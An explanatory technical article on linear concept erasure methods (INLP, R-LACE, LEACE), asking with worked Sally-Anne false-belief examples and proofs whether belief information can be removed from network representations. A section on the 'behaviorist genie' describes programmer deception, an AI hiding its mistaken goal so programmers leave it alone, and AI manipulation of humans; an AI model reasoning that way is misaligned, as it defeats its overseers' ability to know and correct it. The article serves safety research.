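# Limits of linear concept erasure for removing mental-state information from neural networks

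## What it would mean to erase a belief from a network

Concept erasure methods edit a neural network's internal activations so that a chosen property of the input can no longer be predicted from them. Researchers have tried these methods mostly on attributes such as gender and on grammatical categories. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) give two motives for erasure, which are fairness, where a classifier should not use a person's gender or race, and interpretability, where researchers remove a concept to see how the model's behaviour changes. Most of the well-known methods are linear, which means they aim only to prevent simple, linear predictors from recovering the property.

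A less familiar target for erasure is a network's information about someone else's state of mind, for instance that a person in a story believes something false. "Information" here can mean several different things, so one has to define it before asking whether linear erasure could remove it.

### Representations, probes and erasure

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A language model does this at every position in the text, with roughly one position per word. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is a *representation*, written x. The individual numbers have no predefined meaning. A *concept*, written z, is a property of the input that people have labelled, such as the part of speech of a word or the gender of the person a text describes.

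To find out whether x carries z, researchers train a *probe*, a separate and usually much smaller model that predicts the label from the representations alone. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and a probe that predicts parts of speech from the representations in one of the network's layers. Training the probe does not change the network.

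A linear probe multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If each representation is a point in space, the probe succeeds when a flat sheet can separate the points with the concept from those without it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word "probe" for such classifiers and pointed out that they measure only linear separability. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can draw curved boundaries and respond to combinations of numbers. For example, it can learn to detect when exactly one of two numbers is large, which a linear probe cannot do.

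High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that low accuracy means either that the information is absent or that the probe was too weak to find it. The second ambiguity is more serious for erasure, because the usual evidence that an erasure worked is low probe accuracy.

A stronger probe is the obvious remedy, but it may score well by memorising. Belinkov describes a check in which researchers gave probes randomly assigned labels, so that only memorisation could help. Nonlinear probes tended to do well even on these labels, which casts doubt on their high scores elsewhere. Some researchers therefore prefer the simplest probe that works, while others argue that only the most powerful probe gives a fair estimate of how much information is present. The most powerful probe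 is probably the better choice for checking whether a concept is really gone, as long as it is tested on enough examples that it did not see in training.

*Concept erasure* is an edit to the representation x meant to make the concept z unpredictable from the edited version. The edit may leave information about z that some probe can still recover (*residual information*), or it may destroy useful information about other things (*collateral damage*).

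The three linear methods discussed most often are iterative nullspace projection (INLP), relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE) and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). They have a narrower goal than earlier methods did. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), researchers came to regard earlier removal methods as unsuccessful, and much of the later work aimed only to block linear classifiers because that was more tractable.

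### The marble and the three labels

Developmental psychologists have a standard test of whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. Two dolls, Sally and Anne, act out a scene. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. Most children under four answer "the box".

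Three labels describe the scene. The *belief label*, b, is where Sally thinks the marble is, and the *reality label*, r, is where it actually is. The *false-belief label*, f, indicates whether b and r differ. With two hiding places, there are four possible combinations of b and r, and a small change to the plot produces each of them.

| b: Sally thinks | r: the marble is in | f: is her belief false? | A plot that produces the case |
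|---|---|---|---|
| basket | basket | no | Anne leaves the marble alone |
| basket | box | yes | Anne moves it while Sally is away (the standard test) |
| box | basket | yes | Sally watches Anne move it, then leaves, and Anne puts it back |
| box | box | no | Sally watches Anne move it, and it stays there |

With two possible locations, any two of the labels determine the third. If the marble is in the box and Sally is mistaken, she must think it is in the basket. If the room also has a drawer, a mistaken Sally could have either of two wrong places in mind, so r and f no longer always determine b, though b and r still determine f. The labels also describe only one agent and one question. Anne has beliefs about the marble too, and Sally may have beliefs about Anne's, so a longer story needs many versions of b.

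An engineer who wants to "remove mental-state information" from a language model that reads such stories could mean either of two edits. The first removes b, so that nothing in the representation indicates whether Sally thinks "basket" or "box". The second removes f, so that the representation no longer distinguishes mistaken people from well-informed ones. A representation could lose every direct trace of f and still contain b and r, in which case a later layer can recover f by comparing them. It could also encode f, indicating that someone in the story is wrong, without indicating what that person believes.

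The engineer might also mean that the model should become unable to answer questions about Sally, which is a different goal from both edits. A model can answer incorrectly while its representations still hold the answer, if the later layers do not use it. It can also answer correctly after a successful erasure at one position, because the words of the story are still available at other positions and later layers can work out the answer again. Scores on the questions can also be misleading. A model that ignored Sally and always named the marble's true location would be right in the first and last rows of the table, so it would score well on any set of stories in which people's beliefs are mostly true.

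### The behaviorist genie

The idea of building an AI that knows little about minds is older than the methods for erasing concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, proposed a "behaviorist genie." "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks at a user's request. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, defines the behaviorist kind as one that models minds only through a permitted ("whitelisted") class of models. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. Such an AI might be very good with material objects and technology, and the hope is that this would be enough for some very important task.

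The safety case for erasure is that several dangers seem to require a good model of minds. Arbital lists four: mindcrime, deceiving and manipulating programmers, recursive self-improvement, and modelling distant hostile superintelligences. Belief labels have little to do with the last two.

The connection is closest in the case of deception. Arbital's *Programmer deception* defines it as an AI's decision process optimising for the programmers to have false beliefs, as a means to some other end. In its example, programmers try to build a system that maximises happiness but mistakenly build one that maximises pleasure. The system calculates that there will be more pleasure if the programmers never find out, because they will then leave its goals alone. To plan this way, the system needs some estimate of what the programmers believe and how that differs from the truth. The programmers have a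 false belief about the system's goal, just as Sally has a false belief about where the marble is.

Mindcrime is Bostrom's term for moral harm done inside an AI's computations. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains the worry that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be a person, and might suffer. Erasure looks like poor protection against this harm, because the computation that worked out a belief has already run by the time an edit deletes the belief from a representation.

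The case for the genie was tentative from the start. Arbital calls the restriction very severe and acknowledges that most of the work on making an AI accept correction would remain. In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that people would give up that much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that was nearly under control until it started thinking about people. He thought such a bug would indicate a deeper problem that would cause trouble anyway.

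Erasing a belief is also technically difficult because facts are connected to other facts. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asks how one would build an AI that predicts everything in the world well except the contents of your basement. A naive solution would probably lead the AI to build something that was not officially a model of the basement but did the same job, because having one would improve its other predictions. People's beliefs are at least as connected to other facts as the contents of a basement are, since much of what people do depends on what they think is true. Yudkowsky adds that a good-enough exclusion might suffice for most practical purposes, without perfect ignorance of the excluded facts or perfect prediction of everything else.

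Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, later made a broader case for AI that does not model humans. Their main argument is that such systems are easier to audit. If a system designs a city's transit network without any model of human judgement, a design that looks good to human inspectors is decent evidence that it is good. If the system does model the inspectors, the design may look good because it was tailored to them. They also think that little would have to change for a system with accurate models of humans to start manipulating them. They grant that human models are hard to keep out, since a transit system is for people and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it.

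None of these writers proposes concept erasure for this purpose. Arbital sketches two designs. One is an AI that detects when a modelling problem is turning into a problem about minds and routes it to the permitted models. The other is an AI that does not improve itself and whose builders have carefully limited what it can do. Erasure would be a cruder approach, because it would try to remove part of what a network has already learned about people from human text. Its appeal is that the tools exist and work on ordinary networks.

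### How much erasure is enough

People who erase concepts want different things from the operation, and the weakest of these is much easier to get than the strongest.

Interpretability researchers first used erasure to measure what information a model relies on. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from the representations of BERT, a language model, and checked how well it could still predict words. A linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing that information didn't change word-prediction accuracy, which stayed at about 94%. Removing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. So BERT relied on parts of speech at that point in the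 network and apparently not on phrase boundaries, although a probe could find both.

For this purpose, some residual information may be tolerable, but collateral damage is not, because it makes a concept look more important than it is. Barez and colleagues also warn that unchanged performance after erasure does not prove the information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer another way.

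A more demanding goal is to stop a given output layer from using the concept. If a company trains a simple classifier on edited representations and wants its decisions not to depend on gender, the edit only has to work against the kind of function that the classifier can compute. For a linear classifier, the natural target is linear guardedness, which means roughly that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess. Even then, *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that when a classifier chooses among more than two classes, its predictions can still leak a great deal about the erased concept. A guarantee about linear predictors also does not cover any further nonlinear layers between the edit and the output. Belrose and colleagues state that erasure prevents a model from using a concept only if the predictors that can no longer recover it are expressive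 enough relative to the model.

The strongest goal is absence, where no probe of any kind can learn anything about z from x. The mutual information between x and z is then zero, meaning that knowing one does not change the odds on the other. No further computation on x alone could recover information about z, but in a language model other positions also carry information about the story. Deleting everything would trivially achieve absence, so the real problem is to achieve it while losing as little useful information as possible. *MUtE* (2026) defines optimal erasure as perfect privacy together with the greatest possible usefulness of what remains.

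A behaviorist genie would need information about b and f to be almost entirely absent from its network. Its later layers are nonlinear and, if the genie is worth building, very capable, so they could use whatever a linear edit left behind. The genie would also need to keep r, since an AI that cannot track where the marble is would be of little use for working with material objects. Experiments therefore need to measure how much information about b and f a nonlinear probe or the network's own later layers can still recover after a linear edit that preserves r.

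## How the three linear methods work and what they guarantee

INLP, R-LACE and LEACE each use representations labelled for the concept z to compute one fixed linear edit, which can then be applied to new, unlabelled representations. The methods differ in which directions they remove and in how certain it is that the removal worked.

Belrose and colleagues compare kinds of edit on a dataset of four points in two dimensions, which also fits the marble story. Here +1 means the box, −1 means the basket, and the four combinations of b and r are equally common. A toy network represents each story by two numbers, x₁ = r and x₂ = r + b. The representation is then (1, 2) or (−1, 0) when Sally thinks "box", and (1, 0) or (−1, −2) when she thinks "basket". A linear probe can read b perfectly by computing x₂ − x₁. The task is to erase b and keep r.

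### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP. For a concept with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict z from x. The result is a list of weights, w.
2. Find the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of all points where the weighted sum of the coordinates is zero. This is a flat sheet through the origin, at right angles to w.
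3. Move every representation to the nearest point on that sheet. In matrix form, multiply x by P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw). The classifier now gives the same output for every input.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected data and repeat.

Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so n rounds equal a single projection that removes n dimensions. In principle the process stops when no new linear classifier can beat guessing the most common label, but in the published algorithm the user chooses the number of rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds for word vectors and 300 for BERT's representations of short biographies.

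In the toy example, the least-squares classifier has weights (−1, 1). Projecting onto its nullspace moves the "box" points to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the "basket" points to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). All four now lie on one line, but b is still partly readable because a cut-off between 0.5 and 1.5 classifies three of the four correctly. A second round removes the only remaining dimension and sends every point to (0, 0), which erases r as well as b.

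The second round is necessary because the classifier's weights do not point in the direction in which b moves the data. Changing b changes only x₂, so that direction is (0, 1). The classifier gives x₁ a weight of −1, even though x₁ is unrelated to b, because subtracting r from x₂ cancels the irrelevant part of x₂. The direction (−1, 1) is therefore excellent for reading b but a poor choice for removing it.

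Stopping too early is also a risk. A logistic regression (a standard linear classifier that outputs probabilities) fitted after the first round has its cut-off at zero by symmetry and classifies exactly two of the four points correctly. Someone who checked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that b had been removed.

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the same thing happens much more generally, for normally distributed data of the same form as the toy example. Removing one direction is always enough to erase their concept, but an iterative method takes one round if the coordinates are unmixed and two if they are mixed, even though the mixing is reversible and so loses no information. In an eight-dimensional version, two directions held all the information about the target, but the method removed all eight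 dimensions for every one of the 50 mixings tried at each of four strengths. So if INLP took fifty rounds to erase b from a language model, that would not show that the model spreads b over fifty dimensions.

### Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure

A partly overlapping team, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, fixed the number of dimensions to remove, k, in advance and looked for the best k to take out. They wrote the problem as a game with two opposed objectives:

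min over θ, max over P, of the sum over examples of ℓ(z, θᵀPx)

Here θ is the weight vector of a linear predictor, P is an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as predictions get worse. The procedure adjusts θ to make the loss small and P to make it large. At the solution, P removes the k dimensions whose removal leaves the best linear predictor with the highest possible loss.

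When the loss is squared error and k is 1, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction of the covariance between x and z. The covariance of two quantities is positive when they tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when they have no linear relation. In the toy example, x₁ has zero covariance with b and x₂ has positive covariance, so the direction is (0, 1). Removing it sets x₂ to zero and leaves (1, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Removing one dimension was enough, and r remains in x₁. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that INLP's first direction generally differs from this one, so INLP does not find the smallest set of directions.

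Classification normally uses a different loss, for which the R-LACE paper found no exact formula. Searching step by step is also awkward, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. A projection multiplies the directions it keeps by 1 and the directions it removes by 0. To get around the search problem, R-LACE (the R stands for "relaxed") also allows matrices with multipliers between 0 and 1, as long as the multipliers add up to the same total as a true projection's. This larger set of matrices is called the Fantope.

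The algorithm then repeatedly changes θ slightly to lower the loss, changes P slightly to raise it, and moves P back to the nearest matrix in the Fantope. At the end it rounds P to a true projection by removing the k directions that P suppresses most. In experiments on gender, removing one dimension this way had the same effect as about 100 rounds of INLP.

INLP and R-LACE are more similar than their descriptions suggest, since both use a probe to predict the concept and an edit to make that prediction fail. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives the R-LACE objective as a special case of a more general scheme. It also presents a variant of INLP that makes a small update, rather than a full projection, before training the next probe.

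### Linear guardedness and the equal-means theorem

INLP and R-LACE came without a simple test of whether an edit had succeeded against every linear predictor, not just those somebody had trained. Belrose and colleagues supplied one. Their definition of success covers convex losses and predictors of the form Ax + c, where A is a matrix of weights and c is a constant. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of the two penalties. Squared error and log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, are both convex.

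The representation x *linearly guards* z if, for every non-negative convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A constant guess ignores x, so using x does not help a linear predictor reduce any such loss.

Checking every predictor and every loss one at a time would be impossible. Belrose and colleagues proved that the definition is equivalent to each of these conditions:

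- The average representation is the same for every value of z.
- Every coordinate of x has zero covariance with z.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output for every value of z.

The proof that equal averages are enough is short. Let pᵢ be the share of examples in class i, μᵢ their average representation, and μ the average representation of all examples. Let Ax + c be any linear predictor and L any convex loss.

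1. The expected loss is the average over classes of the loss within each class: Σᵢ pᵢ E[L(Ax + c, i) | z = i].
2. Jensen's inequality is a theorem which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Applied within each class, it shows that the expected loss is at least Σᵢ pᵢ L(E[Ax + c | z = i], i).
3. Because the predictor is linear, its average output within class i is simply its output at the class average, Aμᵢ + c. The bound becomes Σᵢ pᵢ L(Aμᵢ + c, i).
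4. By assumption every μᵢ equals μ, so the bound is Σᵢ pᵢ L(Aμ + c, i).

The last expression is the expected loss of a predictor that outputs Aμ + c whatever the input. So for any linear predictor there is a constant guess that does at least as well. ∎

The proof in the other direction shows that equal averages are necessary. Take two classes, coded 0 and 1, with averages μ₀ and μ₁, and let p be the share of examples in class 1. Under log loss, the best constant guess is to predict class 1 with probability p. At that guess, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the predictor's weights is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), which is minus the covariance of x with z. If the averages differ, the slope is not zero, and giving the predictor small weights in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. Belrose and colleagues prove the same for any number of classes.

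By the theorem, b was not guarded after INLP's first round in the toy example, because the "box" points averaged (0.5, 0.5) and the "basket" points (−0.5, −0.5). The fitted classifier still had chance accuracy. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem does not imply that b is guarded when accuracy is at chance, or the reverse. *Null It Out* defined guarding by accuracy. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* defines it by how much a predictor can reduce its log loss, which is Belrose and colleagues' definition restricted to that one loss.

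### Least-squares concept erasure

Making the class averages equal is an algebra problem. Suppose the edit is x′ = Px + c. The covariance of x′ with z is PΣxz, where Σxz is the covariance of x with z, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣxz = 0. For a concept with two values, Σxz points along the difference between the class averages, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, so P only has to send that one direction to zero.

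Many matrices do this, including the one that sends everything to zero. LEACE picks the one that changes the data least, as measured by the average squared distance between x and x′. It has three steps:

1. *Whiten.* Subtract the mean μ and multiply by W = Σxx^(−1/2), where Σxx is the table of covariances among the coordinates of x. The new coordinates are uncorrelated with each other and all have variance 1.
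2. *Project.* Find the direction of covariance with z in the whitened space, which is WΣxz. Scale it to length 1, call it u, and remove each point's component along u.
3. *Unwhiten.* Multiply by the inverse of W and add the mean back.

For a two-valued concept and an invertible Σxx, the whole edit is

x′ = x − W⁻¹uuᵀW(x − μ)

No guarded edit makes a smaller average squared change than LEACE. We can show this by choosing axes in the whitened space so that one lies along u and the others are at right angles to it. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the components along these axes. Only the component along u is correlated with z, so a guarded edit must give it a weight of zero but can give the others any weight. Because the components are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average squared change in a coordinate is the sum of the squared changes in its weights. LEACE minimizes that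 sum by leaving all the other weights as they were. This holds for each coordinate separately, so LEACE remains the best edit even if changes to some coordinates matter more than changes to others.

In the toy example, Σxx has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and W is 1/√5 times the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 2). Whitening turns the slanted cloud of points into a square with corners at about (0.45, 1.34), (−1.34, 0.45), (1.34, −0.45) and (−0.45, −1.34). The first two are the "box" points. The direction u is about (−0.45, 0.89), and each point's component along u is exactly b. Removing that component moves the two stories with the marble in the box to about (0.89, 0.45) and the other two to about (−0.89, −0.45). Unwhitening moves these to (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

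| Sally thinks | Marble is in | Original | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | R-LACE, k = 1 | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | box | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| box | basket | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| basket | box | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| basket | basket | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
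| Average squared change | | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Is b linearly guarded? | | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

After R-LACE or LEACE, no probe of any kind can recover b from these points, because each location now has one "box" story and one "basket" story. This overlap is a coincidence of the example, since the theorem guarantees only that the "box" and "basket" stories have the same average.

### Why the best projection is oblique

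An orthogonal projection moves each point onto a hyperplane at a right angle, while an oblique projection moves it at a slant. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because they move each point to the nearest place on a given hyperplane. But linear guardedness only requires removing the direction δ, so we can also choose the hyperplane.

Some more algebra shows how the methods are related. With w = Σxx⁻¹δ, the LEACE edit for a two-valued concept becomes

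x′ = x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ) / (wᵀδ)

Up to scale, w is the weight vector of the least-squares classifier, so INLP with least squares removes this direction first. LEACE measures how much of the concept is present along w, where the measurement is most accurate, and subtracts that amount along δ, the direction in which the concept moves the data. INLP both measures and subtracts along w, which leaves the averages unequal. R-LACE with squared error does both along δ, which makes the averages equal but also subtracts variation unrelated to the concept. In the toy example, R-LACE deletes all of x₂, including the part that came from r, while LEACE subtracts only x₂ − x₁, which leaves r in x₂.

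How much this matters depends on whether training follows the edit. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier trained afterwards makes the same predictions from either, provided its loss has a unique minimum and training does not penalise large weights. A linear map can convert (1, 0) and (−1, 0) into (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and back, so neither version holds more linear information. The choice of projection does matter when the network's later layers stay unchanged, as when beliefs are removed from an already trained language model. A later layer that reads r from x₂ would still work after LEACE but would fail after R-LACE.

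Oblique projections can lengthen vectors. LEACE moves (1, 0) to (1, 1), for example. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of language models in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing, the activations in some models grew until the computation broke down. They fixed this by blending the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection, just enough to stop the total variance from growing. The blend still guards the concept, because a weighted average of two matrices that send δ to zero also sends δ to zero.

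Oracle LEACE, also from Belrose and colleagues, makes a smaller edit but needs the true label of each example during the edit. With two classes, it shifts each class so that both have the same average. It would be hard to use on b outside an experiment, because someone would have to know what Sally thinks in each example before making the edit.

### Other routes to equal averages

Two simpler methods reach the same condition. Mean projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), uses an orthogonal projection to remove the direction between the two class averages. In the paper's gender experiments, one such projection guarded the concept about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. Most of INLP's other effects appeared after the concept was guarded, which suggests that the later rounds mainly did damage.

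In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which orthogonally removes the directions that covary most with the concept. If SAL removes every direction that covaries with the concept, the concept is linearly guarded. A two-valued concept has only one such direction, so SAL, mean projection and the squared-error version of R-LACE all make the same edit.

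With more than two classes, equalising the averages requires removing more dimensions, but at most the number of classes minus one. Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP on 18 parts of speech in BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360, but a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

### Fitting data and new data

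LEACE, SAL and mean projection calculate their edits from sample averages and covariances. The edit makes the class averages match exactly on that sample, but how well they match on new data depends on how well the sample represents the population. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* distinguishes guardedness in a dataset from guardedness in the population behind it, and leaves open how closely the first implies the second.

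One common check on LEACE is to train a linear probe on the same data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a probe trained to its optimum on that data must output a constant, so its AUROC will be exactly 0.5. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random example with the concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 means no information.) The check is worthless because this result follows from the algebra, however badly the edit works on other data.

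The gap can be large. Jin and colleagues generated random data with 1,024 dimensions, in which the label depended only on whether the first coordinate was positive. Deleting that coordinate would have erased the label completely. They instead estimated the difference between the class averages from a sample, projected it out, and trained a new probe on new examples. The probe's AUROC was 0.881 when the estimate used 100 examples and 0.572 when it used 8,000, still above the 0.5 expected by chance.

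This happens because small errors in many coordinates add up. In this setup, the true difference between the class averages has a length of about 1.6. With 50 examples per class, the sampling errors in the other 1,023 coordinates have a combined length of about 6.4, so the direction removed is mostly noise. With 4,000 per class, their combined length falls to about 0.7. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they applied a version of LEACE with a stabilised covariance estimate to a vision model's representations of hands touching objects. A fresh probe's AUROC was 0.876 when they fitted the edit on 100 images and 0.647 when they used 6,000.

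Erasing b would present the same difficulty, and probably a worse one, because a few hundred labelled stories are not many for a representation with thousands of dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues also caution that their method assumes the training data come from the same distribution as the data it is later applied to. An edit fitted on stories about marbles and baskets therefore has no guarantee for an email in which a programmer misunderstands what a system is doing.

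The table compares the methods for a concept with two values. "Guarantee" refers to the fitting data only.

| Method | Guarantee | Dimensions removed | Cost to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | None after a fixed number of rounds; linear guardedness only once the class averages match | One per round; 35 to 300 rounds in the original experiments | One trained classifier per round |
| R-LACE | Linear guardedness at the exact solution; the gradient search comes close | k, chosen in advance; one was enough for gender | Many alternating gradient steps; about 100 times slower than LEACE |
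| SAL and mean projection | Exact linear guardedness | One | The class averages |
| LEACE | Exact linear guardedness, with the smallest average squared change | One | The class averages, the covariances of x and one matrix decomposition |

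## Why equal class means can leave the concept readable

LEACE makes the average representation the same in every class. The classes can still differ in other ways, such as how widely their representations spread, and a nonlinear probe or a later layer can use any such difference to recover the concept. How much of a concept survives linear erasure therefore depends on how the classes differ beyond their averages, and the problem is particularly bad for false beliefs.

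### Spread and skew

Take a single number x and two equally common classes. In class 0, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In class 1, the mean is also 0, but the variance is 9, so values are typically three times as far from 0. The covariance between x and the class is zero, so x already linearly guards the class and LEACE leaves x unchanged.

A probe that responds to the size of x does much better than chance, because small values are more likely in class 0 and large values in class 1. The two are equally likely where

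e^(−x²/2) = (1/3) e^(−x²/18)

Taking logarithms gives x² = (9/4) ln 3, or |x| ≈ 1.57. The rule "class 1 if |x| is above 1.57" correctly classifies 88% of class 0 and 60% of class 1, an average of 74%.

A network needs only two ReLU units in the next layer to apply this rule. A ReLU, a standard nonlinear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The average of |x| is about 0.8 in class 0 and 2.4 in class 1, so the concept is linearly readable again one layer after the class averages of x matched.

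Even the linear rule "class 1 if x is above 1.57" is right 62% of the time. This is consistent with the equal-means theorem, which covers convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Accuracy can be much higher when the distribution is more lopsided. Suppose x is always 0 in class 0, while in class 1 it is −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1. Both classes have a mean of 0, yet the rule "class 1 if x is below −0.5" is right for all of class 0 and 90% of class 1, a balanced accuracy of 95%.

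A logistic regression would miss this completely. With equally common classes, the best constant guess has a log loss of 0.693. A predictor that favours class 1 when x is negative slightly lowers the loss on nine out of ten class-1 examples, but raises it by more on the tenth, where x is +9. The average loss is 0.94 with a weight of −1 on x, and still 0.699 with a weight of only −0.1. The theorem guarantees that no nonzero weight beats the constant guess, so the fitted model ignores x.

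So *LEACE*'s abstract slightly overstates the method's effect when it describes it as preventing all linear classifiers from detecting a concept. He and colleagues note that a linear score can also be informative by AUROC when the class means are equal. In the lopsided case, ranking by −x gives an AUROC of 0.9.

When erasure is only approximate, a classifier can also be highly accurate while its log loss stays close to that of guessing. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* describes a classifier that always gives the correct one of two labels a probability slightly above one half. If that probability is 0.51, the classifier's accuracy is 100%, but its log loss is 0.673, barely better than guessing. Auditors should therefore search directly for the most accurate cut-off, as well as fitting a logistic regression.

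### A false belief is an exclusive-or

The false-belief label f is a natural example of a concept with equal class averages. Suppose that a representation consists of two numbers, x = (b, r), where +1 means the box and −1 the basket, as before, and that the four kinds of story are equally common. Sally is mistaken when exactly one of b and r is +1, so f is the exclusive-or of b and r.

The stories with true beliefs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those with false beliefs are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both classes average to (0, 0), so x linearly guards f, and LEACE with f as its label changes nothing. But the product b·r is +1 for every true belief and −1 for every false one, so a probe that can multiply recovers f perfectly. Two ReLU units can too, since ReLU(b − r) + ReLU(r − b) is 0 when Sally is right and 2 when she is wrong. A single linear cut-off that classifies the belief as true only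 if b + r is above 1 is 75% accurate.

If the network also stored f as a third number, b·r, LEACE would remove only that number, and the next layer could still recover f by comparing b and r.

In a different mix of stories, with everything else unchanged, the marble is in the box 75% of the time, and Sally is wrong 20% of the time wherever the marble is. The average of r is 0.5 among both true and false beliefs. The average of b is 0.5 among true beliefs, where b equals r, and −0.5 among false ones, where b equals −r. The averages now differ, and the difference δ points along b.

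The LEACE formula for two classes measures the concept along w = Σxx⁻¹δ and subtracts it along δ. In these stories b has mean 0.3 and variance 0.91, r has mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, and their covariance is 0.45. Up to scale, this gives w = (1, −0.6). The amount that LEACE subtracts from b is then

(b − 0.3) − 0.6(r − 0.5) = b − 0.6r

Subtracting this from b leaves 0.6r, while r itself does not change.

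| Sally thinks | Marble is in | Her belief | Balanced: share | Balanced: after LEACE on f | Unbalanced: share | Unbalanced: after LEACE on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | box | true | 25% | (1, 1) | 60% | (0.6, 1) |
| basket | box | false | 25% | (−1, 1) | 15% | (0.6, 1) |
| box | basket | false | 25% | (1, −1) | 5% | (−0.6, −1) |
| basket | basket | true | 25% | (−1, −1) | 20% | (−0.6, −1) |

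In the unbalanced stories, the edit deletes Sally's belief entirely, so both numbers now depend only on where the marble is. Someone who saw the numbers could still guess b correctly 80% of the time, but only because people in these stories are usually right. No probe of any kind can recover f, because Sally is equally likely to be wrong wherever the marble is.

So the same network, method and label produced no edit in one dataset and a complete deletion of b in the other. The size of the imbalance doesn't matter, because the edit depends on the direction of the covariance and not on how large it is. If the marble were in the box in 51% of the stories, the averages of b would differ only slightly, but the difference would still point along b and LEACE would still replace b with 0.6r.

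A finite sample of balanced stories would rarely be exactly balanced unless someone constructed it that way. Otherwise, chance imbalances would determine which direction in the plane LEACE removes. The remaining number would be a mixture of b and r, and f could still be read from its size unless the mixture contained only one of them.

Careful researchers usually balance the stories so that a probe can't score well by always guessing that the belief is true. But balancing also equalizes the class means of f, which leaves a linear eraser nothing to remove. If LEACE then fails to remove false-belief information, the cause might be the balanced dataset rather than anything particular to the network.

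The choice of label matters just as much. With b as the label, LEACE turns the balanced stories into (0, r). This removes both b and f, because whether Sally is mistaken cannot be determined from r alone. An engineer who wants to remove information about whether a person is mistaken should probably not use "is this person mistaken?" as the label.

### Matching more than the averages

An obvious response is to equalise more than the class averages. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the equal-means theorem to polynomial probes, which are sums of products of the coordinates. A *moment* of order n is the average of a product of n coordinates. First-order moments are the ordinary averages, and second-order moments include the average of b·r. If every moment up to order N is the same in each class, no polynomial probe of degree N or lower has a smaller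 expected convex loss than the best constant guess. The converse also holds for log loss, so if any of those moments differs between classes, some polynomial probe of degree N or lower has a smaller expected log loss than the best constant guess.

In the balanced stories, the two classes of f have the same first-order moments but differ at the next order, since the average of b·r is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. An eraser that equalised second-order moments would have to remove this difference.

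Matching the moments of the two classes up to a fixed order is not enough in general. Suppose that x has many independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the concept is the product of k of them. The average of any product of fewer than k coordinates is then the same in both classes, so a polynomial probe of degree below k gains nothing, even though the product of the right k coordinates equals the concept exactly. The false-belief label is the case k = 2.

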